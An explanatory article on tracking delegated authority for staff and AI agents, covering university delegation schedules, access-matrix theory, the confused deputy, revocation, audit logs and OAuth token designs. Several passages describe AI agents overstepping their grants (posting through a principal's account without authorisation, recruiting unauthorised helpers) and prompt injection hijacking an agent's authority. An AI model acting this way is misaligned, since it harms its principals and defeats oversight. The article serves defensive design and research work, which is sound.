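# Tracking delegated authority over staff and AI agents so that gaps do not go unnoticed

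## What delegated authority is and how gaps in it arise

A person, committee or piece of software has delegated authority when someone else has given it the power to make decisions for an organisation. A university or company can sign a contract only through people, and each signatory's right to sign must trace back, step by step, to the governing body. The party that acts is the delegate, which lawyers call an "agent", and the party it acts for is the principal. Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), quotes the standard American definition of agency, under which the principal agrees that the agent shall act on its behalf and under its control, and the agent consents.

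An authority gap is a mismatch between the decisions an organisation makes or needs and the valid grants of authority behind them. People often notice a gap because a system refuses the action or a form comes back unsigned. A silent gap produces no refusal, alert or visibly missing entry when it arises.

### A schedule of delegations

Many organisations write their delegations down in a schedule. The University of Otago's *Schedule of Financial Delegations*, which the New Zealand university's Council approved in December 2025, is an ordinary example. The Council lets the Vice-Chancellor, who runs the university, sign deeds and contracts worth up to $7.5 million, and two Council members sign anything larger. The Vice-Chancellor in turn lets deputy vice-chancellors sign contracts up to $2.5 million and approve single purchases under $1 million. The purchase limit is $500,000 for pro-vice-chancellors,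 $75,000 for managers of academic cost centres, and $5,000 for some administrative staff within their own division or school. A pro-vice-chancellor with budget approval may also appoint new professional staff, but a cost-centre manager may not appoint anyone.

Each entry is a grant, meaning a single act of delegation. It should state who may decide what, within what limits, for how long, and who the authority comes from. The holder of a grant has a decision right, the recognised right to make that kind of decision for the organisation. Passing delegated authority on to someone else is called redelegation. For example, Otago's Chief Financial Officer may redelegate certain payment powers to other staff if the Vice-Chancellor approves. Under the rule of attenuation, redelegated authority may be narrower than its source but never wider. The purchase limits follow this rule, shrinking at every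 step down the chain.

The University of Surrey's *Scheme of Delegation* (2025) is looser on this point. It generally lets holders of authority delegate it further, provided they follow university policy and report and record the delegation. The Council and Vice-Chancellor can still exercise functions they have delegated, so two parties may hold the same decision right at once. The Council must make a few decisions itself, such as appointing the Vice-Chancellor or approving the university's budget.

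Withdrawing a grant of authority is called revocation. If a vice-chancellor revokes a finance officer's power to pay bills, somebody has to decide whether the staff who got their powers from that officer still have them. That person needs an authority register, a maintained record of every grant in force and of those that have changed, expired or ended, because a schedule of the top-level grants is not enough.

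### Authority, permission, capability and accountability

People use these four words loosely, and many gaps begin where someone takes one for another.

| Term | Question | A case where it parts company with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | What may the delegate do? | A manager may approve a $60,000 order, but someone has set the purchasing system to stop that manager at $50,000. |
| Permission | What does the system allow? | A manager left the post in March, and the old login still approves orders in April. |
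| Capability | What can the delegate do? | A clerk who knows the manager's password can approve an order that the clerk's own login would refuse. |
| Accountability | Who answers for it? | A head of department answers for an order that a team member placed on the department's budget. |

The difference between authority and capability matters most for software. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from an industry group called the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu point out that people keep the two apart through rules, professional norms and the understanding that being able to do something does not make it allowed. A program keeps them apart only if someone builds in the checks, and without them it acts up to the limit of what it can do. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a research agent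 that has all the tools it needs to construct a valid order to a broker, although its authority excludes placing orders.

A good result does not show that a system acted within its authority. Bucci and Lu write that a system can do a task accurately while exceeding its grant of authority, or cause damage while staying within a badly drawn one. Overstepping therefore means acting beyond the grant, whether or not harm follows. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a test of AI agents, applies the same standard. In one of its cases, an agent completed its task but posted a reply through its principal's account without the principal's authorisation, which counts as a violation regardless of what the reply led to.

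Delegating authority does not always transfer accountability. Under the University of Edinburgh's *Delegated Authority Schedule*, authorised signatories can commit the university to spending, but budget holders and heads of schools remain responsible for compliance with the financial rules. Accountability cannot be transferred to software. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues argue in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, another draft from the same foundation, that an agent that exists for minutes or seconds can never be the responsible party. Responsibility falls on whoever gave it the task, or perhaps on the suppliers of the model and tools.

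Authority and permission can also merge. At Surrey, the limits on purchases below £100,000 are set in the finance software and the purchasing procedure, not in the scheme. This is convenient, but if someone enters the wrong limit in the software, an auditor can check it only against the procedure.

### Two kinds of gap

One kind of gap is an action without a valid grant. Suppose an Otago cost-centre manager with a $75,000 limit wants to buy $90,000 of equipment. If the manager enters the order in a purchasing system that holds the limit, the system rejects it and everyone concerned knows. If the manager signs the supplier's paper contract instead, nothing blocks the purchase or alerts anyone. The supplier has little reason to check the schedule, and may be able to hold the university to the contract under the doctrine of apparent authority. If the bill then arrives as three invoices of $30,000,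 every entry in the accounts will look correct.

The other kind of gap is a decision that the scheme assigns to no one. Surrey acknowledges at the start of its scheme that no such scheme can be exhaustive, and there is a gap in its table for consultancy and similar services that the university sells. The Vice-Chancellor approves very-high-risk work, the Provost high-risk work above £250,000, an executive dean medium-risk work below £250,000, and a head of school low-risk work below £50,000. Work on the university's standard terms counts as low risk, so a routine £100,000 consultancy job on those terms fits none of the four lines. Most readers would probably send it to the executive dean, and the Vice-Chancellor, who holds authority for daily operations, could presumably decide it. But the table has no blank cell to show the gap, and nothing in it would alert a head of school who approved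 the job out of habit.

A missing authority holder is easier to notice when the absence stops a process. If an executive dean leaves and the approval system has no account to send a contract to, the system returns the contract and somebody has to appoint a stand-in. Surrey's table for research contracts has the opposite fault, since a medium-risk contract above £250,000 matches both the Provost's line and the executive dean's. This overlap is better than having no holder, unless the Provost and the dean each leave the decision to the other.

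### When the delegate is software

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to choose actions and carry them out through software tools. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines agents by their capacity to make decisions and act towards complex goals with limited human supervision (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). Kolt describes how the model breaks a goal into smaller tasks, keeps notes in external storage, and uses other programs to search the web, read company data or make a payment. It can repeat this process many times, fetching new information and revising the plan, before it returns a result.

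An AI agent often receives its authority in a sentence or two of ordinary language. Schedules of delegation can be vague too. Otago's entry "Second signature on all contracts" could mean that every contract needs a second signature or that the officers concerned may supply one. But instructions to agents usually leave far more open. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) links agents' wide discretion to the fact that they interpret vague and under-specified requests. Kolt gives the example of an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction does not specify which platform the agent may use, which customers it may approach, or whether it may hire help. Agency law requires a human delegate to interpret such words reasonably in light of what the principal wants, and sometimes to go back and ask. It is uncertain each time whether an AI agent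 will do either.

A supervisor can read the week's purchase orders, but Bucci and Lu observe that software may redelegate authority too quickly for manual oversight to be practical. Bucci and colleagues add that an agent may no longer exist by the time a log entry about it appears.

Gaps can also arise from the login an agent uses. The easy way to give an agent access is to let it use its principal's login. Bucci and colleagues call this impersonation and compare it to telling a friend your secret code for a night club. You cannot shut the friend out without changing your own code, and the club cannot tell which of you came in. They count an arrangement as delegation only if the principal can revoke the delegate's permission separately and the records attribute each use to the delegate. Organisations also give agents service accounts, which are logins that belong to a program instead of a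 person. According to an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, when three agents share one service account, all their actions look the same in the logs.

Agents can also recruit helpers halfway through a task. The O'Reilly article describes a finance assistant that has access to a database of customer transactions and asks a second agent to summarise some of them. The second agent is now working on customer records, though no policy ever gave it access. The article calls this a "ghost permission". The gap is silent because each call between the two agents succeeds and the log shows one service calling another. Limiting each agent also does not limit what they can do together. In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei and Xiong (2026) give the example of two agents that are each allowed one purchase and together make two. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero,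 2026) draws on the study of human organisations, where subordinates carry out a certain range of orders without thinking about them. If each agent in a long chain does the same, a small misreading of the principal's intent at the top can pass down the whole chain unchallenged.

### Old problems or new ones

In a post that drew on public comments on its concept paper, NIST called many of these challenges "not new" and said identity management has faced them for decades. *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* argues that authorising an agent need not differ much from letting a calendar application read a user's calendar, although an agent's autonomy calls for more care. The classic example of misplaced authority, the "confused deputy" problem, is also older than AI agents. In Bucci and colleagues' version, Alice is not allowed to write to a billing log, but she asks a service that can write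 to it to put its output there. The service uses its own permission to follow her instruction and wipes out the billing records.

Wei and Xiong think that agents differ in kind because they break an assumption of access control, the branch of computer security that governs who may do what to which data. Access control has always assumed, they say, that trusted code fixes the set of possible requests in advance, but an agent chooses its own tools, their order, its helpers and when the job is done. In their example, an agent could either draft a report itself from approved records or send the same records to an outside analysis service to produce it. Permissions that exactly match the second plan would satisfy the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its job requires. They would still be excessive, because the first plan does not require disclosing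 the records. Booth and colleagues treat this point as unresolved, and ask how anyone can establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment.

This seems right as a contrast with ordinary software, but it is weaker as a contrast with people. A purchasing manager also chooses the supplier, the order of work and the assistants, and no employer lists those choices beforehand. Employers rely on judgement, the threat of sanctions and a pace that a supervisor can follow. Kolt doubts that these methods carry over to agents, because rewards and penalties may not change how an agent behaves, and monitoring may fail at its speed and scale. An agent has something close to an employee's discretion but works at a program's speed, whereas organisations' controls for employees assume slowness and their controls for programs assume predictability. Bucci and Lu similarly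 conclude that old principles of delegation must now work under new conditions.

### What makes a check structural

A check is structural when it is built into the action, so that nobody has to remember to perform it. If a purchasing system refuses to issue orders above a manager's spending limit, enforcing the limit does not depend on the manager's honesty and an auditor's diligence, as it would if the limit were only printed in a schedule. An enforcement point is the place where a system compares an action with the delegate's authority and allows or refuses it.

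Bucci and Lu set two conditions for an enforcement point to work. It must check each action against the authority that exists at that moment, because a grant that was valid at login may have ended since. It must also refuse the action whenever it cannot confirm that authority exists, even if the only reason is a network failure. They concede that a revocation can still arrive at the same instant as the action, and that someone has to decide in advance what happens then. They also warn that a digital credential tends to record a class of permitted actions but not the purposes and conditions of the original grant. An enforcement point will then allow actions that match the credential but go against the principal's intent.

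None of this helps when nobody has the authority to make a decision, since no action may ever reach the enforcement point. The structural check then has to confirm that the schedule itself assigns every case to somebody. Surrey's table for services has four levels of risk and three bands of value, divided at £50,000 and £250,000. Five of the twelve combinations have no line of their own.

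## Theory: why gaps stay silent and what a record can prove

A gap can go unnoticed even when nobody has broken into a system and every component works as intended. Bucci's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, another draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, concentrates on such cases and describes five ways delegated authority fails.

### Five ways delegated authority fails

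Authority is badly bounded if a grant covers more than the task needs or outlasts the task. If a company gives an agent access to its payroll for the year-end accounts and sets no end date, the agent can still read everyone's salary in June. Bucci calls such access a standing grant and notes that these grants accumulate. A ban on redelegation would not help, because people who cannot pass on part of their authority tend to share a login that carries all of it.

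Attestation fails if no verifiable record ties an action to the grant that allowed it. Bucci reports a working system that signed the authorisation and the request as two separate documents. An attacker attached a different request to a valid authorisation. A single signature covering both documents fixed the flaw.

Enforcement fails if a system checks authority when a session begins but not when the agent acts. One result is what Bucci calls "ghost execution", in which credentials keep working after their purpose has ended. An agent that reorders parts for a product will keep ordering them after the company drops the product, because its credentials are still valid and every policy check passes.

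Authentication, which establishes who is acting, fails if an attacker gets an agent to reveal its credentials and then uses them. The log will record the attacker's actions as the agent's. Bucci also warns against relying too much on successful authentication, because knowing who someone is does not establish whether they should still be acting.

A delegate may also misinterpret a valid instruction, for example by buying the wrong kind of milk. A person who is unsure can call and ask, but an agent with no way to ask questions carries on and may repeat the mistake many times before anyone checks.

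According to Bucci, time makes all five failures worse, because the authority someone checked when granting it may no longer exist when the agent uses it. This explains the payroll and spare parts examples very well, but the milk example less well, since the delegate can buy the wrong kind a minute after hearing the request. Delay only makes such mistakes more likely, as circumstances change from what the speaker had in mind.

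### Checked at one time, used at another

Programmers call this problem "time of check to time of use". A program checks that a file is harmless, someone swaps the file, and the program opens the new one. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study of the problem in agents built on language models, and it used 66 realistic tasks. It tested rewriting the prompts, monitoring whether the data had changed, and fusing tools so that less could happen between check and use. Together, the three measures reduced the share of agent runs with the weakness only from 12% to 8%.

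In those tasks, the data change between the check and the use, while in Bucci's cases the authority changes. An agent's login may renew automatically overnight, but that does not mean the purpose for which someone set up the agent the previous morning still applies.

The principal can change too. Someone can revoke a director's delegations the day the director resigns, but if the director is slowly losing the capacity to make decisions, no single event prompts a revocation, and the director may be unable to make one. Bucci wants systems to track whether the principal can still stand behind a delegation, on a scale of five states from normal to permanently incapacitated. Bucci concedes that who should make that judgement is an open legal question.

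Even an enforcement point that checks authority at the moment of action may not be enough, because the action may take effect later or somewhere else. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that a helper agent can keep working after its parent has changed the plan, and that a stored copy of a document can remain after the right to read the original has ended. A retry can also repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown.

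Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a case where all the usual signs of a shutdown are misleading. In organisational terms, two departments, A and B, share a program that runs on a remote machine. Department A's agent puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. Department A then cancels the task, receives a confirmation, revokes the agent's credential and sees that the agent's own process has ended. But the queue has already accepted the message, so the shared program can still turn the reservation into a purchase. Shutting the program down would also stop department B's work. If the program simply keeps running, it may continue to act on the authority A has withdrawn, because B's authority is still in force.

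Their remedy starts by recording a cut-off, after which nobody can issue new authority under the old grant. Each provider then installs a "fence" that blocks further effects under that grant, and the system accounts for every message in transit. In their tests, the late effect got through in two runs with only a cancellation and one with only a cut-off, but not in two runs with both a cut-off and fences.

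The procedure has three possible outcomes: the old authority has no effects still to come, it has some, or the result is indeterminate. The result is always indeterminate if a provider offers no way to query or block its pending work, and a timeout never counts as evidence that no effects remain. The entry "revoked" in an authority register therefore shows only that someone withdrew the grant, and its effects may still be to come.

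### The access matrix

Computer scientists were working on these questions in the 1970s, when many users began to share one machine. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes a system's permissions as a table called the access matrix. It has a row for every subject, such as a user or a running program, and a column for every object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A fixed set of commands changes the table by entering or deleting rights and by creating or destroying subjects and objects. A command may require certain rights to be in the table before it runs.

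In one example of an access matrix, Sam creates two files, Code and Data, and becomes their owner. Sam then gives Joe the right to execute Code and read Data, so Joe's row now has "execute" under Code and "read" under Data. The cells do not show who gave Joe these rights, for what purpose or until when, so an access matrix leaves out most of what makes up a grant.

Two principles from the same period govern how to use such a table: least privilege, which section one introduced, and complete mediation, which requires a check on every access. A related rule is to list what is allowed and refuse everything else. If someone forgets to list a permitted action, a user is refused and complains, so the gap gets noticed. An action missing from a list of forbidden ones goes through, and nobody has a reason to mention it.

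Agents make complete mediation, as well as least privilege, harder to achieve. Zhou and Zhang explain that one action can set off effects in other tools and services, each of which needs its own check.

### The confused deputy

An action can pass every check and still be wrong. Section one's billing log example comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers using Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, so Tymshare let it write to any file in the directory where the statistics were stored. The billing file was in the same directory. When a customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote the bills.

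Hardy traces the accident to the compiler having authority from two sources. It had the customer's authority to write the debugging output and the company's authority to write the statistics, but no way to keep the two apart. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong when somebody granted the extra permission. To foresee this, that person would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file, and most people don't check that much before granting a permission.

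Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy's preferred solution is a capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The compiler holds one for the statistics file, and the customer supplies another for the debugging output. A customer who has no capability for the billing file cannot supply it as the place for that output.

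*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection as a variant of the same problem. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. The sender of an email has no authority over a company's files, but the agent reading the email may. If the agent follows an instruction in the email, it uses its principal's authority for the sender's purposes. Checking for a valid credential doesn't prevent this, because the agent has one. Surapani and colleagues argue that the check has to establish whether the right principal authorised this particular action for this task.

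### Whether a right will leak

Before giving someone a right, an administrator may want to know who else could end up with it. Checking who holds the right now is not enough, because the recipient may be able to pass it on or change the rules about who may do so. Harrison and colleagues call a system safe for a given right if no sequence of commands can enter that right in a cell of the access matrix that lacked it. They proved that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary system is safe.

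The proof makes an access matrix behave like a computer. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a fixed list of rules. Mathematicians already knew that no procedure can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues build a copy of the machine out of rights:

1. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
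2. A subject's rights over itself stand for the symbol in its cell. The subject for the cell that the machine is reading has one more right, which stands for the machine's current state.
3. Each rule of the machine becomes a command that deletes some of these rights and enters others. If the machine moves beyond the tape it has used so far, the command also creates a new subject.

The right that stands for the final state then appears in the matrix exactly when the machine reaches that state. A procedure that could decide every question about leaks could therefore also decide which Turing machines reach their final state, which is impossible. Harrison and colleagues add that for at least one fixed set of commands, no procedure can answer the question for every starting matrix.

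Safety is decidable for some restricted systems. One restriction is that each command performs only one operation, but then no command can both create a file and record its owner, and Harrison and colleagues call such systems "not terribly realistic". Safety is also decidable if no command can create subjects or objects, although the time needed probably grows exponentially with the size of the matrix. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* cites a specific system, described by Jones, Lipton and Snyder in 1976, for which the time needed grows only in proportion to the system's size.

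Individual cases can be easy as well. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li give the example of a system in which only someone who can already read a file can let others read it. If nobody can read the file at the start, nobody ever will. They also found and repaired two errors in the 1976 paper, whose main results still hold. They object to its definition of a leak, which includes a person regaining a right they had lost. Under that definition, a manager regaining purchasing authority after leave would count as a leak. Tripunitara and Li would rather ask whether someone who lacked a right at the start can gain it, but they show that this question is also undecidable.

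The most useful restriction on AI agents may be to stop them from changing the rules. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) proves that under certain conditions nothing an agent does can directly alter the stored authorisations, and notes that the safety question then becomes decidable. The agent can still change them indirectly, by drafting text that a person with authority approves and publishes. In a test of this route without a filter, 75 of 90 single edits changed what someone was authorised or obliged to do.

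The undecidability result limits prediction much more than it limits checking. Harrison and colleagues point out that it is easy to tell whether a given command would leak a right from the current matrix, so an enforcement point can still check each command. But no general method can determine, for every set of rules an organisation might adopt, whether a right could ever leak. A schedule with a few dozen posts and shrinking limits is probably simple enough to analyse by hand. Whether a right could leak would always be decidable if no command could create new entities, and letting agents create further agents and set their permissions adds such commands.

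### What ordinary logs leave open

Auditors have a different problem because they work after the event and must match each action to the delegation it was carried out under. Mishra and Sharad (2026) prove in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that ordinary logs do not contain enough information to do this. Both work at Splunk, which Cisco owns.

In their example, an agent works under two delegations at once. The log contains six actions in a file store (Drive), a chat service (Slack) and a document site (Confluence), grouped into two traces, A and B. Each trace links the actions in one chain of cause and effect.

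| Logged action | Trace | Delegation, first reading | Delegation, second reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read a Drive file | A | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Read Slack messages | B | 2 | 1 |
| 3. Read another Drive file | A | 1 | 2 |
| 4. Read a Confluence page | B | 2 | 2 |
| 5. Post a Slack message | B | 2 | 1 |
| 6. Write a Drive file | A | 1 | 2 |

The first reading treats each trace as one delegation. Mishra and Sharad contrast this with grouping by tool, which puts all the Drive actions under delegation 1, but the two groupings are the same because trace A contains all the Drive actions and nothing else. The second reading in the table is a real alternative, and their general proof allows it. In that reading, one delegation covers reading a file and some messages and then posting a summary, while the other covers reading a file and a page and then writing a document.

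Suppose delegation 1 forbids posting to Slack, delegation 2 allows it, and both allow everything else. An agent that posts to Slack stays within its authority if it acts under delegation 2 and oversteps if it acts under delegation 1, but the log is identical in both cases.

For the general proof, let *E* be the set of logged events, and let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be two delegations. The log contains the events, the causal links between them, and attributes such as who acted, on what and when, but not the relation *R* that assigns events to delegations. Let *S* and *S*′ be two different subsets of *E*, each containing some but not all of the events. One possible *R* assigns *S* to *d*₁ and the remaining events to *d*₂. Another assigns *S*′ to *d*₁ and the rest to *d*₂. Both produce the same log, so nobody can infer *R* from the log. For six events and two delegations, there are 62 such assignments.

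The proof is simple and depends entirely on the assumption that the logged attributes carry no information about the delegation. It does not apply to an organisation that issues a separate credential for each task and logs which one the agent used. Many organisations do not do this, and they need to record the delegation when the action happens, because better analysis of the same log will not recover it.

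### Four requirements for a record

Mishra and Sharad call a system delegation-observable if an investigator can find everything done under a delegation, and under any redelegation of it, without guessing from the times of events. They derive four requirements:

1. Every event carries a lasting identifier for the delegation it belongs to.
2. The record keeps authority separate from causation. One delegation may cover actions that did not trigger one another, and one chain of actions may involve several delegations.
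3. The record links each redelegation to its source, so that an investigator can retrieve a grant and all its descendants together.
4. Different tools' logs use the same terms for actions and resources. If one tool logs "get" and another "download", both should appear as "read".

Many systems already attach a session or task number to each event, but this isn't enough to track a delegation. A session number identifies one run of a program, and a delegation may involve many. If an agent asks a helper in another system for a figure, the helper's work has its own session number. If the first attempt fails and the agent tries again, there may be a third. These separate numbers don't show that the runs belong to one delegation, or that the helper's authority came from the first agent.

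If an action has no delegation number in the record, an auditor cannot tell whether nobody authorised it or the logging failed, and will be tempted to assume the harmless explanation. Mishra and Sharad therefore put a gateway, a program that the agent's requests pass through, between the agent and its tools. If the gateway finds no delegation, it writes "unbound/unknown" in the record. Schedules of delegation have a similar weakness, because a decision with no line of its own may be one that the governing body has kept for itself or one that nobody thought of.

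If an action has no entry, the gateway cannot help directly, because the agent may have used a tool that the gateway does not cover. An investigator can only compare the record with a list of the tools the agent was expected to use and ask why one is missing. The extra recording takes little storage or time, at least on a small scale. In a trial with about 70,000 events, it added 247 bytes per event and less than a third of a millisecond to 95% of requests.

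### When a gap cannot arise silently

An organisation could truthfully say that authority gaps cannot arise silently if three conditions held at all times:

1. Every action passes an enforcement point before it takes effect, and the enforcement point refuses anything it cannot confirm.
2. Every action names a live grant that covers it, and every grant further up the chain is live too.
3. Every kind of decision that the organisation may need to make has a holder who is able to make it.

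Under the first two conditions, an action without a valid grant is refused, and somebody can see the refusal. Under the third, every decision has a holder. The claim is then true almost by definition, and the hard part is making the conditions hold.

The first condition fails wherever an action can bypass the enforcement point, as when a manager signs a paper contract or an agent uses a tool outside the gateway. It also fails when a queued message takes effect after the check. Bucci observes that most systems carry on when they cannot complete a check, which amounts to failing silently. Carrying on is sometimes right. For example, a hospital may prefer to let an unconfirmed doctor open a patient's record in an emergency. Bucci accepts such exceptions if the designers choose and justify them explicitly, and an alert each time one occurs would keep them from being silent.

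The second condition can fail even when an agent names a grant for every action, because it may name the wrong one, by mistake or because an attacker supplied it. To prevent this, Mishra and Sharad have the gateway issue the identifiers and tie each to an authenticated principal. Bucci uses the term "shadow delegate" for a helper recruited by an agent that lacks permission to redelegate. Such a helper escapes notice in much the same way as the "ghost permission" in section one.

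Valid grants can also combine to allow something nobody would have approved. Mishra and Sharad describe an insider who issues ten delegations, each to read one sensitive document, and an eleventh to share material outside the organisation. All eleven are in force, and every action falls within one of them. An investigator can still connect them afterwards because they all trace back to the same person. Preventing the combination would require a limit on what the delegations allow in total, and Surapani and colleagues count such limits among the main unsolved problems in the field.

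The third condition is hard to check because it depends on a complete list of the decisions an organisation may face. A program can confirm that each of the twelve combinations in Surrey's table has a holder, but it cannot list a kind of work that the university has never done. A catch-all clause that gives the vice-chancellor everything the schedule does not mention formally closes this gap, but someone still has to notice that a case needs referring. If nobody makes a necessary decision, such as renewing an insurance policy, an enforcement point has no action to examine, so only a deadline entered in advance will raise an alert.

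Vague grants are the most serious obstacle, because they undermine the second condition even when every part of the system works. An enforcement point has to determine whether a grant covers an action, yes or no. A grant for "purchases under $75,000" is usually clear enough for that, but Mishra and Sharad's example instruction, "Summarize our Q4 sales performance", is not. Their agent reads a sales spreadsheet, searches the customer database, opens a table of employees' pay and shares a detailed breakdown in a large Slack channel. Even perfect records would list all four actions under a single live delegation. Mishra and Sharad treat opening the pay table as an expansion of scope, and most managers would probably agree, but someone who wanted to know what the sales team's commissions had cost might have expected the agent to look there.

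*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) expresses the difference mathematically. If the limits of a grant are exact, the permitted actions form a definite set, which the paper calls a delegation envelope. The agent acts freely inside the envelope, asks at its boundary, and escalates or abstains outside it. If a system must infer the limits from ordinary language, it can only estimate the probability that an action *a* falls within them. It then allows the action if

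Pr(*a* is within the limits) ≥ α(*R*(*a*)),

where *R*(*a*) measures how serious the action is and the threshold α never falls as seriousness rises.

Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and the estimates are accurate. Of a hundred actions that only just meet the threshold, about five will exceed the grant. All five will refer to a live grant, pass the enforcement point and leave a complete log entry. With a higher threshold, the principal would be asked about some of them, but also about many actions that were within the grant. Bucci warns that people who get too many such requests grant broad authority to make them stop.

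## Designs for recording and enforcing delegation

Suppose a firm lets its purchasing manager spend up to £50,000 on an order. The manager authorises an AI agent to place orders of up to £5,000 each and £40,000 a month in total, and the agent recruits two helper agents to do the buying. The firm now needs a record of what the manager granted and a way to keep all three agents within those limits. Engineers have designed ways to do both, though most designs deal with only part of the problem.

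### What a grant has to record

*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a payment protocol that records each grant of authority to an agent as a set of fields. Most of the fields below come from that paper.

| Field | Entry in the example | Gap it closes |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The purchasing manager | Someone grants authority they never had |
| Delegate | The ordering agent, under its own identifier | A shared login hides who acted |
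| Purpose | Routine supplies for the Leeds office | The agent keeps buying for a project that has ended |
| Actions | Place orders with approved suppliers | The agent uses any tool it can reach, such as the one that adds suppliers |
| Limit per act | £5,000 an order | A single order goes beyond what the manager would leave to a program |
| Limit in total | £40,000 a month | Small orders add up to a large sum |
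| Period | 1 January to 30 June | The grant outlasts the need for it |
| Redelegation rule | Two helpers, who may not recruit others | An unauthorised helper does the buying |
| Revocation conditions | The manager leaves or changes post | The agent acts for someone who has lost the authority |
| Version | Version 3, from 1 March | An auditor tests an old order against a new limit |

A field in a delegation record closes the gap it is meant to address only if a person or program checks it before the agent acts. This check is hard when the field gives a purpose as vague as "routine supplies".

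Blackburn and colleagues also record the thresholds above which a person must approve, which helps with decisions that nobody would otherwise have authority to make. For example, an order for £12,000 that exceeds the threshold goes to the manager. If no threshold were recorded, the agent might drop the order and nobody would buy the goods.

### Tokens that name both parties

When the agent contacts the purchasing system, it has to show whose authority it is using. OAuth, the standard that lets people give an application access to their accounts without sharing a password, does this with tokens. A token is a digital pass that tells a service who is asking and what they may do. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the standard also known as RFC 8693, define how a program can trade one token for another. In the example, the exchange would work like this:

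1. The manager signs in and receives a token in the manager's name. The agent has a token of its own.
2. The agent sends both tokens to the firm's authorisation server and asks for one that the purchasing system will accept.
3. The server checks that this agent may act for this manager. It then issues a token with the manager as the subject and the agent as the actor.
4. When a helper takes over part of the work, the exchange happens again. The new token has the helper as the actor, with the agent nested inside that entry as the previous actor.

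The same standard also allows impersonation, in which the new token has no entry for the actor and the log will list the manager as the person who placed the order.

Even with delegation tokens, two systems may record the actor differently. McGuinness (2026) notes in the draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications lack a consistent way to represent delegation relationships, so organisations use their own conventions. An auditor who follows an order from one system to another may lose track of the agent.

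*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends OAuth with a credential for agents. A service can use it to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and what that person has permitted. The credential can also describe the agent's limitations. In one example, a doctor's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal that treats the agent as able to do everything the doctor can. The agent cannot process video, so it misses a specialist's recorded assessment and bases its diagnosis on the text alone. With information about this limitation, the portal could have requested a human review.

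South and colleagues also explain why a limit should not exist only in the agent's instructions. If a user gives an agent a credit card number and tells it to stay within a budget, the limit depends on the agent's reliability and its resistance to attack. They propose storing the card with the booking service and having the service enforce the limit.

Muruaga (2026) points out in *Bounded Agents* that token exchange records a chain of delegation but does not reduce authority along it. It also does not account for what the delegate has already done. If the purchasing system checks only that each order is within the £5,000 limit, the agent's token still authorises a ninth £5,000 order in a month, although eight would use up the £40,000.

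### Narrowing authority along a chain

Muruaga's design has the system work out what each new delegate may do, so that the agent cannot decide this for itself. A scope *S* has four parts: the resources *R* that a delegate may use, the types of action *A* it may take, the classes of data *D* it may handle, and the combinations of actions *X* that it must not carry out in one session. A helper's scope combines the scope of the agent that recruited it with the scope of the helper's own role:

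*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

The helper gets only the resources, actions and data that are in both the agent's scope and its own role's scope, but it inherits every prohibition from either. Suppose the agent may search catalogues, place orders and cancel them, while the helper's role allows searching, ordering and adding suppliers. The helper may then only search and order. If the agent must not combine reading confidential quotes with emailing outsiders, the helper must not either, even if its role allows both.

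Muruaga's system enforces the prohibited combinations by recording what has happened in the session. Once an agent has read the quotes, the system blocks it from emailing outsiders.

The design also sets ceilings, including on the length of the chain, the number of irreversible effects and the computing cost, that cannot rise from one delegate to the next. Muruaga proves that the set of resources a hijacked delegate could damage never grows along the chain, provided each delegate inherits its parent's record of what has been used. But the theorem compares each delegate only with its parent. Two helpers that each have no more authority than the agent may still do more damage together than the agent could alone.

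### Relationship graphs

A token's contents stay fixed after the server issues it, even if circumstances change. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026), both at a Huawei research centre, therefore store delegations as links in a graph and search it each time an agent makes a request.

When a helper tries to place an order for the Leeds office, such a system would:

1. find the people who may place orders for Leeds themselves, including the manager;
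2. follow the links from those people to their agents and helpers, ignoring any link whose conditions do not hold at that moment;
3. find the agents that have an active session in the part of the organisation that covers Leeds;
4. allow the order only if the helper appears in the results of both steps 2 and 3.

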